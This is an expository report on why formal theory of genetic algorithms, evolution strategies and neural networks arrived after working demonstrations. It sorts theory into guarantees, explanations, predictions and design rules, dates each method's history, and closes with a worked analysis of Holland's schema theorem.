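# Theory lagging experiment in AI: genetic algorithms, deep neural networks and the late arrival of formal understanding

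## What theory means here, and how its lateness can be measured

Genetic algorithms and deep neural networks are two families of methods in artificial intelligence (AI). Genetic algorithms take their basic idea from natural selection, and neural networks from nerve cells. Researchers improved both largely by trial and error. Many people in the field think AI generally develops this way, with researchers finding a method that works first and learning why it works later, if at all.

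The best-known statement of the claim came out of a dispute between Ali Rahimi and Yann LeCun. In December 2017 Rahimi gave an award talk at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and compared the field's practice to alchemy. In a passage quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), he said that alchemy was fine for photo sharing, but that AI systems now govern health care and public debate, and he wanted those systems to rest on verifiable knowledge. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that engineering artifacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and included the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and the computer among his examples. Synced (2017) reported his view that scepticism like Rahimi's was the main reason the field ignored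 neural networks in the 1980s.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a stronger claim than "almost always". It says that for complex systems such as large language models, "practice necessarily precedes theory, and may permanently outpace it". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with "necessarily". He regards the imbalance as a feature of deep learning, and points out that earlier AI programs, which manipulated explicit symbols by rules, were easy to understand but coped poorly with the world. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that people still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, but argue that a theory is coming. Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as theory and on the date from which its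 lateness is measured.

### A genetic algorithm on six bits

Suppose a van can carry 10 kilograms, and there are six parcels to choose from. They weigh 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3 kilograms and earn delivery fees of 6, 7, 3, 8, 2 and 4 euros. A string of six bits describes a load. For example, 110000 means that the first two parcels go in and the rest stay behind. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of such strings, usually random ones, and computes a score for each, called its fitness. Here fitness is the total fee, or zero if the load is too heavy. The strings 110000 and 011010 both weigh 7 kilograms, and they score 13 and 12. Selection picks parents, with a bias towards the fitter strings. Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their tails. With a cut after the second bit, these two parents produce 111010, which weighs exactly 10 kilograms and scores 18, and 010000, which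 scores 7. Mutation flips an occasional bit at random. If it turns on the fourth bit of the weaker child, the result is 010100, which scores 15. The children form the next generation, and the loop repeats until time runs out or the scores stop rising.

The best of the 64 possible loads is 111010, which any computer could confirm by checking them all. With 100 parcels there are about 10^30 loads, too many to check. The loop still runs in the same way, but it may not find a good load. A popular account is that crossover combines good fragments. Both 110000 and 111010 match the schema 11****, a pattern that fixes the first two bits and leaves the others free. This match is not evidence that the algorithm found a good fragment and kept it, because the result came entirely from a convenient choice of cut. Genetic algorithms are one branch of evolutionary algorithms, which search by variation and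 selection, and some evolutionary algorithms don't use crossover.

### A neural network and its training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer's output is the answer, for instance the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A deep network has several such layers.

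Training needs two more things besides the formula and a set of examples. One is a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on those examples. The other is a rule for changing the weights, and Simon and colleagues write its basic form as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A network with one weight is enough to show how the rule works. Its formula is $wx$, its only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, and its loss is the squared error. At $w = 1$ the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. After enough repetitions, $w$ settles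 near 3. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training a large network applies it to billions of weights at once.

The answers to the training examples are already known, so a network is useful for its generalisation, which is its performance on examples not used in training. The update rule doesn't refer to new examples, yet trained networks do well on them. This is probably the fact about deep learning that most needs explaining.

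Theory here means an explanation of why a method works at all. Anyone with the code for a genetic algorithm or a deep neural network can log every bit string or weight at every step, so "nobody understands it" cannot mean that nobody knows what the computer is doing. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the process, since none of it is hidden. Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, also distinguishes Rahimi's complaint from the "black box" problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions, such as why a bank's network refused a certain loan.

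### Four things that go by the name of theory

Researchers mean different things by "theory". Doerr (2024), who works on evolutionary algorithms, uses it in *A Gentle Introduction to Theory (for Non-Theoreticians)* to mean results with a rigorous mathematical proof. He counts the building block hypothesis, the popular account of crossover, among the unproven claims that guide or misguide people's thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Communications of the ACM that "the real juice" often comes from clear but informal verbal explanations. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, denied that the problem was one of theory and wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could follow.

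This report distinguishes four terms. A guarantee is a theorem that bounds what a method will do under stated assumptions. An explanation is an account of why a method works that holds up in experiments. A prediction is a quantitative statement about a system's behaviour, made before measuring it. A design rule is a theoretical result that settles a choice for the builder.

Gregor (2006), in *The Nature of Theory in Information Systems*, drew up a similar list for the study of computer systems in organisations, sorting theories by whether they aim at analysis, explanation, prediction or prescription. The last three correspond closely to the terms above, although her explanations need not be testable. Analysis, for her, is description without causal claims or forecasts. A plain account of the genetic algorithm's loop would qualify, which is a good reason not to count analysis as theory here.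 She has no separate class for guarantees. She uses the weather to show that prediction is possible without explanation, since people can predict rain from the look of the clouds without knowing how rain forms. Case studies can also explain why users who had no say in a new computer system end up dissatisfied with it, without enabling anyone to forecast how dissatisfied they will be.

A hypothetical method, Shuffle, shows how far apart the four can be. It plans a delivery round of 20 stops. At each step it usually swaps two stops in the best order so far, but about once in a thousand steps it tries a random order instead. It keeps the new order if the route is shorter. Dispatchers like it because it produces a decent route within a minute.

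A two-line proof guarantees that Shuffle eventually finds the best route. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible orders, so each step has a chance of at least 1 in 2.4 × 10^21 of hitting the best one, and the chance of missing it forever is zero. At a million steps per second, the resulting bound on the average wait is about 77 million years. The theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why Shuffle has a decent route after a minute. Meaningness' essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* argues that convergence proofs, which show that an algorithm reaches the right answer in the limit, are worth little to AI if quick arithmetic shows that the algorithm would still be far from that answer after a trillion years.

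Suppose the dispatchers log thousands of runs and notice that the excess length of the route falls by a fifth whenever the running time doubles. They use this pattern to forecast the result of an overnight run, which nobody has tried, and get it right. They have a prediction without an explanation. Later somebody suggests that Shuffle works because swaps remove places where the route crosses itself. When she blocks those swaps, the routes become bad, while blocking an equal number of other swaps has little effect. She has an explanation, but it doesn't give a figure for the overnight run. A design rule would give the right rate of random restarts for a given number of stops. Shuffle could easily go without one for decades, with everybody using a rate of one in a thousand because the first programmer happened to choose it.

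Some theory of Shuffle exists from the first day, but the dispatchers would still be right to complain. Deep learning is in a similarly mixed state. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Communications of the ACM that experimental work there "has far outpaced theoretical analysis". Yet Nguyen counts scaling laws, the curves researchers use to forecast the final loss of a large training run before paying for it, as real predictive power, while finding no general way to specify in advance when a network will be reliable. Simon and colleagues describe a rule for scaling a network's settings as its layers get wider. The rule keeps the best learning rate nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one. The mathematics behind the rule concerns networks of unlimited width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it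 does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. They also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case, so a reader who wants guarantees could accept the whole paper and still be disappointed.

### Dating a theory

Measuring lateness takes four dates: the idea, the first working demonstration, the first use on problems of practical size, and the first theory, which needs a separate date for each kind. Theory lag is the time from the first working demonstration to the first theory of a given kind. It is negative if the theory came first. Wait for scale is the time from the first working demonstration to the first use on problems of practical size. With $k$ for the kind of theory,

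$$\text{lag}_k = T_k - T_{\text{demo}}, \qquad \text{wait} = T_{\text{scale}} - T_{\text{demo}}.$$

Say that somebody thought of Shuffle in 1988, got it to work in 1990 and sold it to a delivery firm in 2004. The wait for scale is 14 years. The lags might look like this:

| Kind of theory | First result | Theory lag |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 1989 | −1 year |
| Prediction | 2006 | 16 years |
| Explanation | 2011 | 21 years |
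| Design rule | none by 2026 | at least 36 years |

An average over that column would mean very little. Leaving out open entries like the one here drops the slowest cases and makes theory look faster than it is. Theory can also look slower than it is, because when people work out the theory of a machine that nobody ever gets to run, there is no demonstration to measure from, and a case where theory came first is not counted.

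All of these dates are open to dispute. Ideas rarely have a clear starting date. Simon and colleagues trace the theory of deep learning back to the McCulloch–Pitts neuron and the perceptron, two simple models from the mid-twentieth century, but someone who requires several trained layers would choose a later date. The meaning of "working" also varies. According to Meaningness, an experiment in early AI papers often meant running the program on three small inputs and getting the desired outputs. Standards of practical size change too, since a problem that once filled a mainframe counts as small a few decades later. A method can also win on a research benchmark years before it has a paying customer.

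The date of the first theory is the hardest to set. Doerr admits that researchers have so far mostly analysed simple algorithms on simple problems. The algorithm in his main example keeps a single parent, makes a single mutated child and never uses crossover. Strictly, a theorem about it concerns an evolutionary algorithm, not a genetic algorithm, and a historian who ignores the difference will get a lag that is too short. But requiring a theorem about the full method as practitioners run it is probably too strict. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine-learning research should proceed, draws on philosophers of science who hold that theories are typically partial and apply only in limited situations. It is therefore sensible to give the scope of the result with each date. A field can also accept an explanation for years before the explanation fails a test, and any date based on it must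 then be dropped. A curve fitted to the measurements afterwards does not count as a prediction, however well it fits.

Whether a method has a theory depends on what counts as the method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Zachary Lipton objects to the usual picture of the mathematically tidy techniques that deep networks displaced. He says those techniques succeeded on complex problems only with an extraordinary amount of feature engineering, in which people decide by hand which properties of the data to feed in. No satisfying theory ever covered that work. The theory is therefore in good shape if the method is only the learning algorithm, but a large part of it is missing if the method includes everything people had to do to get results. Genetic algorithms raise the same question, because the user has to choose how a string represents a solution.

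The measured lag can be almost any length, depending on what counts as a demonstration and what counts as a theory. Theory is decades late if measured from a toy demonstration to a full explanation of the modern system, but it may well be early if measured from a commercial product to a theorem about a simplified version of the method. A figure for theory lag is useful only if the same standards apply to every method in the comparison.

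### What each kind of evidence can show

Histories supply the dates and order of events, but they do not establish causes. An explanation may come late because the mathematics is hard, because the effect appears only on large computers, or because nobody needed it very much. The last cause is plausible because, as Nguyen argues, builders have less use for an explanation when more data and computing power keep improving the results.

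A theorem establishes what follows from its assumptions. Doerr values theorems because a proof can cover all bit strings of every length, which no number of experimental runs can do. The drawback, he says, is that a proof gives a weaker guarantee for all instances of a problem rather than a stronger one for the instances that occur in practice.

Explanations need controlled experiments. Meaningness argues that a paper that just reports an architecture's score on a task has not tested anything. A test means running many variants of the program on many variants of the task, with controls, until only one explanation of the success is left. This is hard with neural networks because, as Nguyen notes, several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and researchers came up with many of them after seeing it.

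Rerunning an old method on a newer machine can help show whether it was held back by slow hardware or by a flaw in the idea. If a program from 1990 does well on a current computer with nothing else changed, the idea was sound and needed better hardware. It is hard to keep everything else the same, because today's researchers also have bigger datasets and know which settings tend to work.

LeCun's list includes only artifacts that, on his account, came before their theory. Even a much longer list of this kind could not support "almost always", because it would not show how many cases went the other way. Including comparison cases, in which theory may have come first, helps guard against picking only examples that fit.

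## The historical record of genetic algorithms and neural networks

Genetic algorithms and neural networks both go back to the 1940s and 1950s, when a research computer might have a few kilobytes of memory. Their inventors borrowed from biology for different reasons, and some wanted only to learn about biology rather than build anything useful.

### Evolution on the first computers

*Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) cites an estimate that people independently came up with the idea of evolution in a computer as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed machines that could copy themselves and pass on mutations to the copies, but nobody had run the design on a computer by the time he died in 1957. In 1950 Alan Turing described a way of teaching a machine by mutating its program and giving it feedback. He had tried an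 experiment, but admitted that his own method had been "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful".

According to Dyson, in *Barricelli's Universe*, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli started his first simulation of evolution at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He filled the roughly 5 kilobytes available to him with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of cards. Rhizome describes the simulated world as a row of 512 "genes", each a whole number from −18 to 18. Fixed rules for reproduction and mutation turned each row into the next. Barricelli saw groups of numbers that reproduced together, exchanged material and lived on one another as parasites.

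Barricelli had a theory before he had a program, but the theory was about life. In a 1954 paper that later appeared in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), he argued that Darwin's principle alone could not explain how an evolutionary process like the biological one gets started. He thought symbiosis was also needed, and he tested this by giving his numbers rules that made them depend on each other. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he explained that he gave a concept a biological name if it had some similarity to the biological one. For example, he called a collection of numbers that reproduced as a unit a "symbioorganism".

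Alex Fraser, a geneticist in Australia, wrote programs that look much more like a modern genetic algorithm. *Simulation of Genetic Systems by Automatic Digital Computers I* (1957) explains how to simulate reproduction, recombination (the shuffling of genes) and selection on a computer. *Monte Carlo Analyses of Genetic Models* (1958) describes a run with 50 parents and 100 offspring that differed at six places in their genetic material. Fraser wanted to know whether linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together, slows down selection. In *Simulation of Genetic Systems by Automatic Digital Computers II* (1957), he found no qualitative effect as long as recombination separated the genes more than 0.5 per cent of the time. His programs had all the parts of a genetic algorithm, but he used them to study heredity, and his result doesn't show whether crossover is useful in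 engineering.

### A folding plate in Berlin

In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, evolved a shape without a computer. They wanted to find bodies with low drag, and nobody could calculate the best shape at the time. They tested their methods on a plate made of six strips, joined by five hinges, in a stream of air. According to Rechenberg (2000), each hinge had 51 positions, two degrees apart, so the plate could take $51^5$ = 345,025,251 shapes. The flat shape was known to have the least drag, so the students could tell if a search method failed. They folded the plate into an irregular zigzag and tried to reduce the drag by adjusting one hinge at a time, and then by estimating the slope and following it. Both methods got stuck with the plate in an S-shaped fold, but random changes got past it.

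Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, reduce the method to two rules. First, the experimenter changes all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. Second, the experimenter keeps the new version if it is no worse than the old one, and otherwise goes back to the old one. The students who devised the method called it an evolution strategy. It was an evolutionary algorithm but not a genetic algorithm, because it used one parent, one child and no crossover.

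Schwefel went on to use the evolution strategy on a nozzle for hot water that partly turns to steam. He had no simulation of the flow, so he had to build and measure real nozzles. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* explains that he assembled each nozzle from conical segments 10 millimetres long and mutated their inside diameters in steps of 2 millimetres. He also copied gene duplication and deletion by adding and removing segments, which let the nozzle's length evolve along with its shape. The resulting nozzle worked unexpectedly well and looked very strange, and Beyer and Schwefel recall that it took a while before anyone understood the physics. This delay was in explaining the nozzle, and it would have occurred however someone had found the shape.

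The students took from evolution a procedure to try and the idea of gene duplication, which they might not have had otherwise. Living things show that variation and selection can produce complicated designs, given billions of years and enormous populations. That is some encouragement to anyone trying the same thing with one parent design in a wind tunnel, but it doesn't show how many trials they will need. Evolution therefore gave the students no good reason to expect success within the number of measurements they could make.

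### Early theory for the evolution strategy

Theory followed within a year. *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarises Schwefel's diploma thesis, which was due on 15 March 1965. His adviser had asked him whether the evolution strategy was better than classical methods when there are many variables, and Schwefel began with a search on a smooth slope with two variables. A gradient method has to measure three times, once where it stands and once for each variable, before it can move a distance $s$ in the best direction. Its speed is therefore $s/3$, or about $0.333s$ per measurement. The evolution strategy in the thesis changed each variable by $-s$, 0 or $+s$ with equal probability and measured once. If the best direction lies at an angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 45 degrees, four of the nine possible changes lead uphill, and the expected progress is

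$$\varphi(\alpha) = \frac{s}{9}\,(3\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha).$$

The average over these angles is about $0.342s$, which is hardly an improvement. But the gradient method needs one more measurement for each additional variable, and Schwefel found that the advantage of the evolution strategy grows with the number of variables.

He also found that with a fixed step size, the search can stop at a point where every position it can reach is worse, even though the best solution is somewhere else. To investigate this, he simulated 1.3 million mutations on a Zuse Z23 computer, which took 100 hours. He concluded that the step size should vary.

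In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed two idealised surfaces, a sphere and a corridor, and found that a mutation-based search moves fastest on both when roughly one mutation in five is an improvement. A user can therefore count successes, lengthening the mutation steps if more than a fifth succeed and shortening them if fewer do. This is a full design rule, with a theory lag of seven years.

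These researchers had some theory, but it covered much less than what they did. The 1965 calculation compares speeds on a slope with no traps, but the evolution strategy had become known for escaping a trap that caught the gradient method. Rechenberg derived his rule from a search with one parent on two surfaces that nobody needed to optimise.

Beyer and Schwefel report that engineers who worked with physical experiments welcomed the method, although it had no proof that it would find the best solution, but specialists in numerical optimisation were much more sceptical. Their own field had made great progress in theory and practical recipes in the 1960s, and they saw no need for a random method with a biological story. They liked it even less when Schwefel introduced larger populations and a version that discards all the parents in each generation, however good they are. Schwefel made these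 changes because they helped the search adjust its own step sizes and suited parallel computers, which could evaluate all the children at once. Hardly any expert in the 1970s expected to be able to buy such a computer before 2000. By 1975 researchers had also tried mutations that change several variables in a coordinated way, but for a long time few people made full use of them. Beyer and Schwefel give the shortage of computing power and the lack of thorough theory as reasons.

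### Holland's theory of adaptation

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, began with theory. He wrote his 1959 doctoral thesis on loops in logical networks and published "Outline for a Logical Theory of Adaptive Systems" in 1962. He wanted a general account of how systems adapt, whether species, economies or machines, and the genetic algorithm was one product of that project. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, contains the schema theorem, which describes how the number of strings that match a schema changes between generations.

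By then his students had been running programs for years. John Bagley used the name "genetic algorithm" in his 1967 thesis at Michigan, in which he evolved players for hexapawn, a game on a board of nine squares with three pawns on each side. Kenneth De Jong's thesis, from the same year as the book, moved the method towards optimisation. He tested it on five mathematical functions, each awkward in a different way, including a smooth bowl, one with flat steps, one with random noise and one with many separate holes. The functions had between two and 30 variables, which he coded as strings of 24 to 240 bits. He varied the algorithm's settings and found that populations of 50 to 100 worked well, along with a crossover rate of about 0.6 and a mutation rate of about one bit in a thousand. Other people used similar values for years, although they came from experiments on five functions and not from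 any theorem.

David Goldberg, an engineer, applied genetic algorithms to gas pipelines in his 1983 thesis. In one problem, he tried to minimize the power needed to move gas through a simulated line with ten compressor stations while keeping the pressure within limits. He used four bits for each station, giving a 40-bit string with about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ possible settings, and a population of 50 strings. Other engineers had already solved this problem in 1968 by dynamic programming, an exact method that breaks a problem into stages. Goldberg could therefore check his answers, but a genetic algorithm was not needed to find them.

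In a way, Holland's theory came early but addressed a different problem. De Jong argued in a 1993 paper, *Genetic Algorithms Are Not Function Optimizers*, that Holland had designed his algorithms to model adaptation and that people had then used them to find the best value of a function. An engineer can't necessarily use a theory of how a population adapts during a run to judge whether the best string at the end is any good.

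### Theorems about neurons, then a machine

Neural networks fit the usual story even less well, because the first important paper consisted of theorems. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, published it in 1943. Their artificial neuron is either on or off, and it turns on if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 requires both inputs to be on, and a threshold of 1 requires at least one.

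According to Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network without loops can compute any function whose inputs and outputs are true or false. A network with loops can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do with a finite tape. They also showed that a loop of fixed connections can replace a connection that only starts to work after use. McCulloch was interested in loops because he wanted to explain epileptic activity in isolated pieces of brain, pain that persists after an amputation, and the early stages of memory.

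These results came before experiment, since nobody had yet built such a network. They describe what a network can compute if somebody picks the right connections, but they don't provide a way to learn those connections from examples, which is what people later wanted networks to do.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s, could learn from examples. He built it as a physical machine, the Mark I, with US military funding. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. However, 512 is probably the number of units in the middle of the machine, which had up to 4,096 weights if each unit had a separate weight for each output. Training strengthened or weakened the weights to make the outputs fit the examples. By the early 1960s, researchers had proved that if some setting of the weights classifies all the training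 examples correctly, the perceptron's training rule will find one in a finite number of steps. The proof does not cover sets of examples that no setting can classify correctly, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book made it clear that there are many of these for a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights.

Biology also supplied the design for neural networks. An eye connected to nerve cells was a natural model for a machine that recognises images. The existence of brains proves that some network of cells can do this, but not that a few hundred simple units can, or that Rosenblatt's rule would find the right weights. In Communications of the ACM, the historian complains that calling the weights neurons suggested a direct parallel with the brain. He similarly complains that the biological vocabulary of genetic algorithms added excitement to a form of hill climbing, which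 means repeatedly moving to a better solution nearby.

### Backpropagation and the demonstrations of 1986

Extra layers remove the perceptron's limits, but they make training harder, because a weight in an early layer affects the output only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation solves this by calculating the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, starting at the output and working backwards. Suppose a network has two layers with one unit in each. The input is 2, the first weight is 1 and the second is 3, so the middle value is 2 and the output is 6. The correct answer is 8. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 8) = −4. Multiplying this by the middle value gives the slope for the second weight, −8. Multiplying −4 by the second weight gives the slope for the middle value, −12. Multiplying −12 by the input gives the slope for the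 first weight, −24. Each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights with roughly as much computation as running the network a few times.

Several people developed versions of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus. Control engineers used a similar calculation in the early 1960s to plan flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, written in Helsinki. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*.

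"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) demonstrated its method on small problems. One network, with two units in its middle layer and 17 adjustable numbers including thresholds, learned to tell whether a string of six bits was symmetric. It trained on all 64 possible strings 1,425 times, which left no new examples for testing generalisation. Another network learned facts about two family trees, such as who was whose aunt. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right.

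The three researchers acknowledged that gradient descent might get stuck in a poor solution. In their experience it rarely did, but they had no proof of this. They also said that the procedure, in its current form, was not a plausible model of learning in the brain. Although the units and connections still came from neurology, the training method came from calculus, so the analogy with the brain did not support that method.

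NETtalk was a larger network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986 to convert English text into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time as input and had 80 units in its middle layer and 18,629 weights. In one experiment they trained it on 1,024 words from a transcript of a child talking. It produced the right sound for about 95 per cent of the letters in that text, and for 78 per cent in the next 439 words, which were not used in training.

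Speech researchers at IBM in the 1980s had more data and computing power than NETtalk's builders. According to Communications of the ACM, they collected text to train a statistical model, including 100 million machine-readable words of legal documents from the company's defence against an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They had the data but still needed faster machines, because a mainframe took a night to transcribe each sentence.

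### The 1990s

In the 1990s, many researchers moved towards methods with firmer foundations. Judea Pearl had published his book on Bayesian networks in 1988. These networks connect beliefs to evidence with explicit probabilities, and a user can trace how the system reached its conclusion. Support vector machines, which had a mathematical theory from the start, became a strong rival to neural networks for classification problems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave neural networks one of the 27 chapters in their standard AI textbook, published in 1995.

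Theoretical guarantees were only part of the attraction of these methods. The speech researchers at IBM did well because they had a lot of text and a simple model, and their director joked that the system got better whenever he fired a linguist. Neural networks also found a practical use in these years, despite their weak theory. Bell Labs had been working on reading handwritten digits since the mid-1980s, and in 1996 its technology went into commercial machines that read cheques. Even so, neural networks remained marginal in AI until the 2010s.

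### The dates side by side

The table applies the four dates from the previous section to the methods in this one.

| | Evolution strategies | Genetic algorithms | Perceptrons | Networks trained by backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1964 | 1962 | 1943 | 1974 |
| First working demonstration | 1964: five hinges | 1967: a game on nine squares | late 1950s: 400-pixel images | 1986: 17 weights |
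| Early theory | 1965: speed on a slope; 1971: step-size rule | 1975: schema theorem | 1943: what networks can compute; early 1960s: training guarantee | by 1970: how to compute the slopes; no guarantee of good weights in 1986 |
| First use of practical size | about 1968: steam nozzle | 1983: simulated pipeline, arguably still small | none clear | 1996: cheque reading |

Evolution strategies took about four years to reach scale, genetic algorithms 16 and backpropagation ten. Evolution strategies were probably the fastest because their users measured real objects. They could use a wind tunnel or a test bench, which were available in 1964, while users of the other methods needed a computer.

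Most of these dates depend on what is counted. If Fraser's simulations count as genetic algorithms, the schema theorem came 18 years late rather than eight, and if Barricelli's do, it came 22 years late. If Holland's 1962 outline counts as theory, theory came five years before the first demonstration. Dating backpropagation to 1974 credits Werbos rather than the control engineers and Linnainmaa, who had the calculation earlier but didn't use it to train networks.

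The people who write these histories also have a stake in them. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, trace their field to the late 1950s, which leaves out Barricelli's runs of 1953. Schwefel is a founder of one of the methods he describes there and in his survey with Beyer. Some later writers, by contrast, credit Barricelli with too much foresight. George Dyson told Nautilus that "people weren't ready for him", which assumes that Barricelli was aiming at what came afterwards. The Institute for Advanced Study's short biography, *Nils A. Barricelli*, says he observed punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay the same for a long time and then suddenly give way to new ones, although palaeontologists introduced that term only in 1972.

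Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the history of neural networks as a controversy that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Following other sociologists of science, he argues that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins, because superiority is what the two sides are arguing about. In his account, a side wins by gathering allies, resources and persuasive arguments until the other can no longer compete. The losers then find it increasingly hard to make their case sound plausible, and textbooks present the outcome as the natural result of steady progress. According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

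The claim about technical superiority is probably too strong. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn certain patterns, and no alliance could have changed that. But even a weaker version of the claim makes the table less reliable. If researchers and funders avoided neural networks for much of the time between Rosenblatt's machine and 1986, the length of that gap partly reflects how few people were working on them, so it isn't a good measure of how long the method had to wait for better computers or how hard the mathematics was.

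Olazaran's evidence is also limited by when he collected it. He interviewed researchers in the United States in the autumn of 1989, when the supporters of neural networks had just started to win, and he finished before the field lost interest again in the 1990s. LeCun, who blames scepticism like Rahimi's for the neglect of neural networks, worked on them at Bell Labs and ended up on the winning side. He may well be right, but researchers whose ideas failed for good are rarely asked for their version. According to Beyer and Schwefel, three evolutionary methods from that period survived: evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and evolutionary programming, which Lawrence Fogel developed in San Diego. The others are missing from the table, whether they had good theories or none.

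## What has been proved about genetic algorithms, and when

For many years, people who wanted to explain why genetic algorithms work pointed to Holland's schema theorem. It gives a lower bound on the number of strings in the next generation that match a given schema. The usual form is

$$E[m(H,t+1)] \ge m(H,t)\cdot\frac{f(H)}{\bar f}\left[1 - p_c\,\frac{\delta(H)}{l-1} - o(H)\,p_m\right].$$

Here $m(H,t)$ is the number of strings in generation $t$ that match the schema $H$. $E$ is the expected value, used because selection, crossover and mutation all involve chance. $f(H)$ is the current average fitness of the matching strings, and $\bar f$ is the average for the whole population. The algorithm crosses two parents with probability $p_c$ and flips each bit with probability $p_m$. The strings have length $l$. The order $o(H)$ is the number of fixed positions in the schema, and the defining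 length $\delta(H)$ is the distance from its first fixed position to its last.

The fraction describes selection, which in Holland's algorithm picks parents in proportion to their fitness. The bracket subtracts the losses from crossover and mutation. Crossover can cut a string in $l-1$ places, and $\delta(H)$ of them lie between the pattern's outermost fixed positions, where a cut may break the pattern. Mutation breaks it by flipping any of the fixed bits.

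The patterns 11\*\*\*\* and 1\*\*\*\*1 both have length 6 and two fixed bits. Suppose strings matching either one are 20 per cent fitter than average, with $p_c = 0.7$ and $p_m = 0.01$. Only one of the five possible cuts separates the fixed bits of 11\*\*\*\*, so its factor is 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 1/5 − 2 × 0.01), or about 1.01. Every cut separates the fixed bits of 1\*\*\*\*1, so its factor is 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 − 0.02), or about 0.34. The theorem therefore guarantees slight expected growth for the compact pattern, while the number of strings with the spread-out pattern could fall by two thirds.

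Crossover need not reduce the share of strings that match a pattern. Holland counted every cut between the fixed positions as a loss, and he left out the new matches that crossover creates. Suppose half the strings begin with 1, half end with 1, and the two properties are unrelated. A quarter of the population matches 1\*\*\*\*1. Crossover on its own keeps that share at a quarter on average, because it creates as many matching strings as it breaks.

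The guaranteed growth of 11\*\*\*\* doesn't last long either. Suppose matching strings always score 12 and all others score 10. While the pattern is rare, the population average is close to 10 and the ratio is close to 1.2. As the pattern spreads, the average rises and the ratio shrinks. Once more than 4 per cent of the strings match, the growth factor drops below 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees any growth. The theorem gives a bound for one generation, so the exponential growth that many people inferred from it follows only if the bound is applied repeatedly with the averages held fixed.

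### The building block hypothesis

Holland also proposed that good solutions are built from fit fragments. These spread through the population, and crossover joins them into larger fragments until a whole solution is in place. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014) defines a building block as a short schema with few fixed positions and above-average fitness. Its version of the building block hypothesis is that good genetic algorithms combine building blocks to form better solutions. Heywood's course notes, *Genetic Algorithm and Programming*, use the same name for the more modest observation that the algorithm favours such schemata. The schema theorem gives some support to Heywood's version but not to White's, because it counts copies of a single pattern and doesn't describe what happens when two patterns are combined.

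According to *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007), most people in the field readily accepted the hypothesis because it was attractive and Holland endorsed it without qualification, and they treated it more as an assumption than as something to test. Holland also argued informally from the schema theorem that a binary code is the best way to represent solutions, but White reports that critics later made a convincing case for larger alphabets on some problems.

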